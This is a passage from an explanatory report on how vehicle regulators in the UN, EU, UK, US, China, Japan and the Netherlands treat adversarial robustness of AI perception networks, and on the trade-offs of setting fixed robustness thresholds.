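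The amendment's recitals don't mention AI, but under the Act's original timetable, the instruction did not apply until August 2026, so later revisions will be a better test of whether Article 15 changes what a car maker has to prove. The phrase "taking into account" also gives the Commission wide discretion, and it could decide that the existing scenarios and safety-management duties already cover robustness well enough.

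### Cybersecurity and audit proposals

UN Regulation No. 155, adopted in 2020, covers vehicle cybersecurity. Manufacturers must run a certified cybersecurity management system, assess the risks to each vehicle type and show that they have dealt with them. That assessment could reasonably include a printed patch that hides a pedestrian, and adversarial training against patches could then be part of the response, though robustness to a small epsilon-ball would do little against them.

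*Towards Audit Requirements for AI-based Systems in Mobility Applications* (2023), a study involving the car supplier ZF and Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), argues that Regulation 155 and ISO 26262 do not consider problems specific to AI. It proposes 50 technical requirements or best practices to extend them, and tries out three in an example audit of a traffic-sign recognition system. The example shows that auditors can apply such requirements to a network. Finding out whether networks that pass are safer on the road would still require comparing audit results with driving records.

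### The United Kingdom, the United States and China

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a standard similar to the UN rules'. The government's safety principles must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act leaves the training of perception networks to the manufacturer.

In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is updating its voluntary guidance. It opened a public consultation on 31 July 2026 and plans to close it a year later. Possible chapters cover behavioural competencies (the driving tasks a system must be able to perform), safety cases, and verification with advanced testing methods. NHTSA intends to publish drafts chapter by chapter. A chapter on verification could recommend robustness tests, but manufacturers would not have to follow it.

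China is basing its national regulation on the draft global regulation. Its representative told the UN working party in January 2026 that the national version has additional and more detailed provisions. Specific tests are more likely to appear in those provisions than in the global text, which has to suit countries with very different systems.

### Evidence about the network or about the vehicle

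Regulators and experts disagree about what an authority should examine. One position is that the authority needs evidence about the network itself. UNECE's *AI*, the 2025 proposal that led to the UN's AI group, notes that manufacturers already present vehicles in which AI performs safety-critical functions, but that authorities and their technical services lack a frame of reference for auditing how the AI is developed. An earlier version of the group's UNECE reference document adds that existing rules may need to be evaluated because AI has its own testing and updating needs.

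Japan made a related argument in October 2026 about end-to-end systems, in which one AI model performs the entire driving task from perception to decision-making. It is concerned that outsiders can see little of how such a model makes decisions, that the model's behaviour is difficult to reproduce, and that investigators may be unable to find the cause of an accident. Japan proposes that the UN group first identify the issues, then discuss possible requirements, and only then amend the rules.

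Robust training could help somewhat with reproducibility. If small changes to the camera image cannot change the steering much, replaying an accident with slightly different sensor noise should give a similar result. But robustness is harder to specify for an end-to-end system, which may have no separate output such as "red light" that has to stay the same. The developer has to set a tolerance for steering or braking instead, and several manoeuvres may be safe in the same situation.

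The other position is that authorities should judge how the whole vehicle behaves and leave the methods to the manufacturer. Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation*, a law firm's analysis, describes the new rules as technology-neutral and performance-based. The terms of reference for the next phase of UN work require future proposals to be the same. This has practical advantages:

- A rule about behaviour still applies when manufacturers change the design of their networks.
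- A test of the whole vehicle includes the tracking, sensor fusion and braking that can correct a network's mistakes.
- The authority does not have to decide which training method is best while researchers still disagree.

Its weakness is that the authority can observe only a small sample of situations, as the parking tests illustrate. A vehicle can pass every scenario and still have a network that a sticker would fool. The authority would learn this only if it asked for a test with stickers, or if the manufacturer reported one in the safety case.

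Software updates make the problem worse because retraining can change a network's outputs on scenes that the original tests never covered, and repeating those tests would not reveal the change. A robustness test on a large set of stored images would take far less time than repeating the road trials, so it could serve as one check after each update if the images were representative.

The Netherlands has proposed a third approach, an "AI management system" that would complement the existing systems for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. Authorities would regulate how a company handles data, develops and validates models, controls changes and monitors operation. The Dutch paper argues that this would avoid product-specific AI test procedures and the re-approval of model updates. Robust training would be one of the company's documented methods. The network itself would still need testing,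 because a company can follow a good process and still produce a fragile one.

Another open question is whether a supplier could obtain approval for a driving system separately from the vehicle. In October 2026, the United Kingdom and its approval authority suggested that separate approval could avoid repeated assessments for different vehicle types, but warned of split requirements, withheld information and unclear legal responsibility. Robustness results would not automatically carry over between vehicles, because a camera mounted higher or behind a different windscreen produces different images, and a result on one set of images is only limited evidence about another.

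Any measure that regulators use should predict harm on the road. The European Commission has tested simple indicators of risky driving on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, and the time left before a collision scored 0.832. Supporters of robustness thresholds could similarly test whether vehicles with more robust networks have fewer dangerous incidents. A positive result would be much stronger evidence for such thresholds than another gain on CIFAR-10.

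### What the rules require and what they could accept

None of the published duties described above requires robust training. Several of the rules could accept a robustness result as evidence.

| Rule | Status in late 2026 | Where a robustness result could help |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | Open to objections until about 30 January 2027 | Safety case and virtual testing |
| Global Technical Regulation 26 | Adopted, but needs national rules to bind manufacturers | Safety case and virtual testing |
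| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force, amended in March 2026 | Design provisions against disturbances, and the manufacturer's validation |
| AI Act, Article 15 | No direct duty for type-approved vehicles | Later EU vehicle rules |
| UN Regulation 155 | In force | Measures against attacks on perception |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Enacted in 2024 | Evidence for the comparison with a human driver |
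| NHTSA guidance | Voluntary, under revision | Safety case and verification |

Ayers and colleagues were therefore right that assurance of black-box networks would be a problem for regulators, who were still discussing it in October 2026. So far, the rules have dealt with it mainly through management systems, behavioural tests and monitoring. Manufacturers can seek approval without a formally verified network, and having one doesn't replace the rest of the safety case.

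### A fixed numerical threshold

A regulator could go further and set a minimum robustness figure. This would give manufacturers a clear target and let an independent laboratory repeat the test. It would also stop manufacturers from choosing a convenient attack, such as the one that made the RobustDet detector look far more robust than it was.

The rule would have to specify the perturbation set, the image resolution, the test images and the attack or verifier. Some of these choices would affect which networks pass for reasons unrelated to safety. If the threshold were 65% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 2/255, the standard network from the 2026 verification competition would pass with 66.04% and the wider one would fail with 60.28%. Yet the wider network may be just as robust, so the rule would favour networks that are easy to verify.

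A model could meet a threshold for accuracy under attack and still misread many clean images. If the gesture-recognition robot needed at least 70% accuracy under attack, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 would pass with 77.0%, although it misread almost a third of clean images. The ordinary version, which misread only 6.5% of them, would fail. The regulator would therefore also need to set a minimum clean accuracy, preferably with separate limits for critical objects such as distant pedestrians.

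Fixed thresholds also become outdated as attacks improve. AutoAttack often lowered earlier robustness scores by more than ten points, so a network that passed a threshold based on an older attack could have been much weaker than it seemed. The UN group responsible for the next phase has until January 2029 to deliver its draft amendments, and attack methods can change a lot in that time. Regulators could require testing in the regulation and specify the attack in a document that is easier to update, but manufacturers would then want assurance that the test would not change during an approval.

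The valet-parking rules suggest a more flexible design. The manufacturer could declare the range of fog, glare or patch sizes that its perception system can handle. The authority could then choose test conditions within that range and set the pass mark for the vehicle's intended use, so a shuttle on a fixed route and a motorway lorry would face different tests. This would tie the figure to a hazard, but authorities would need enough expertise to notice when a manufacturer had declared too easy a range.
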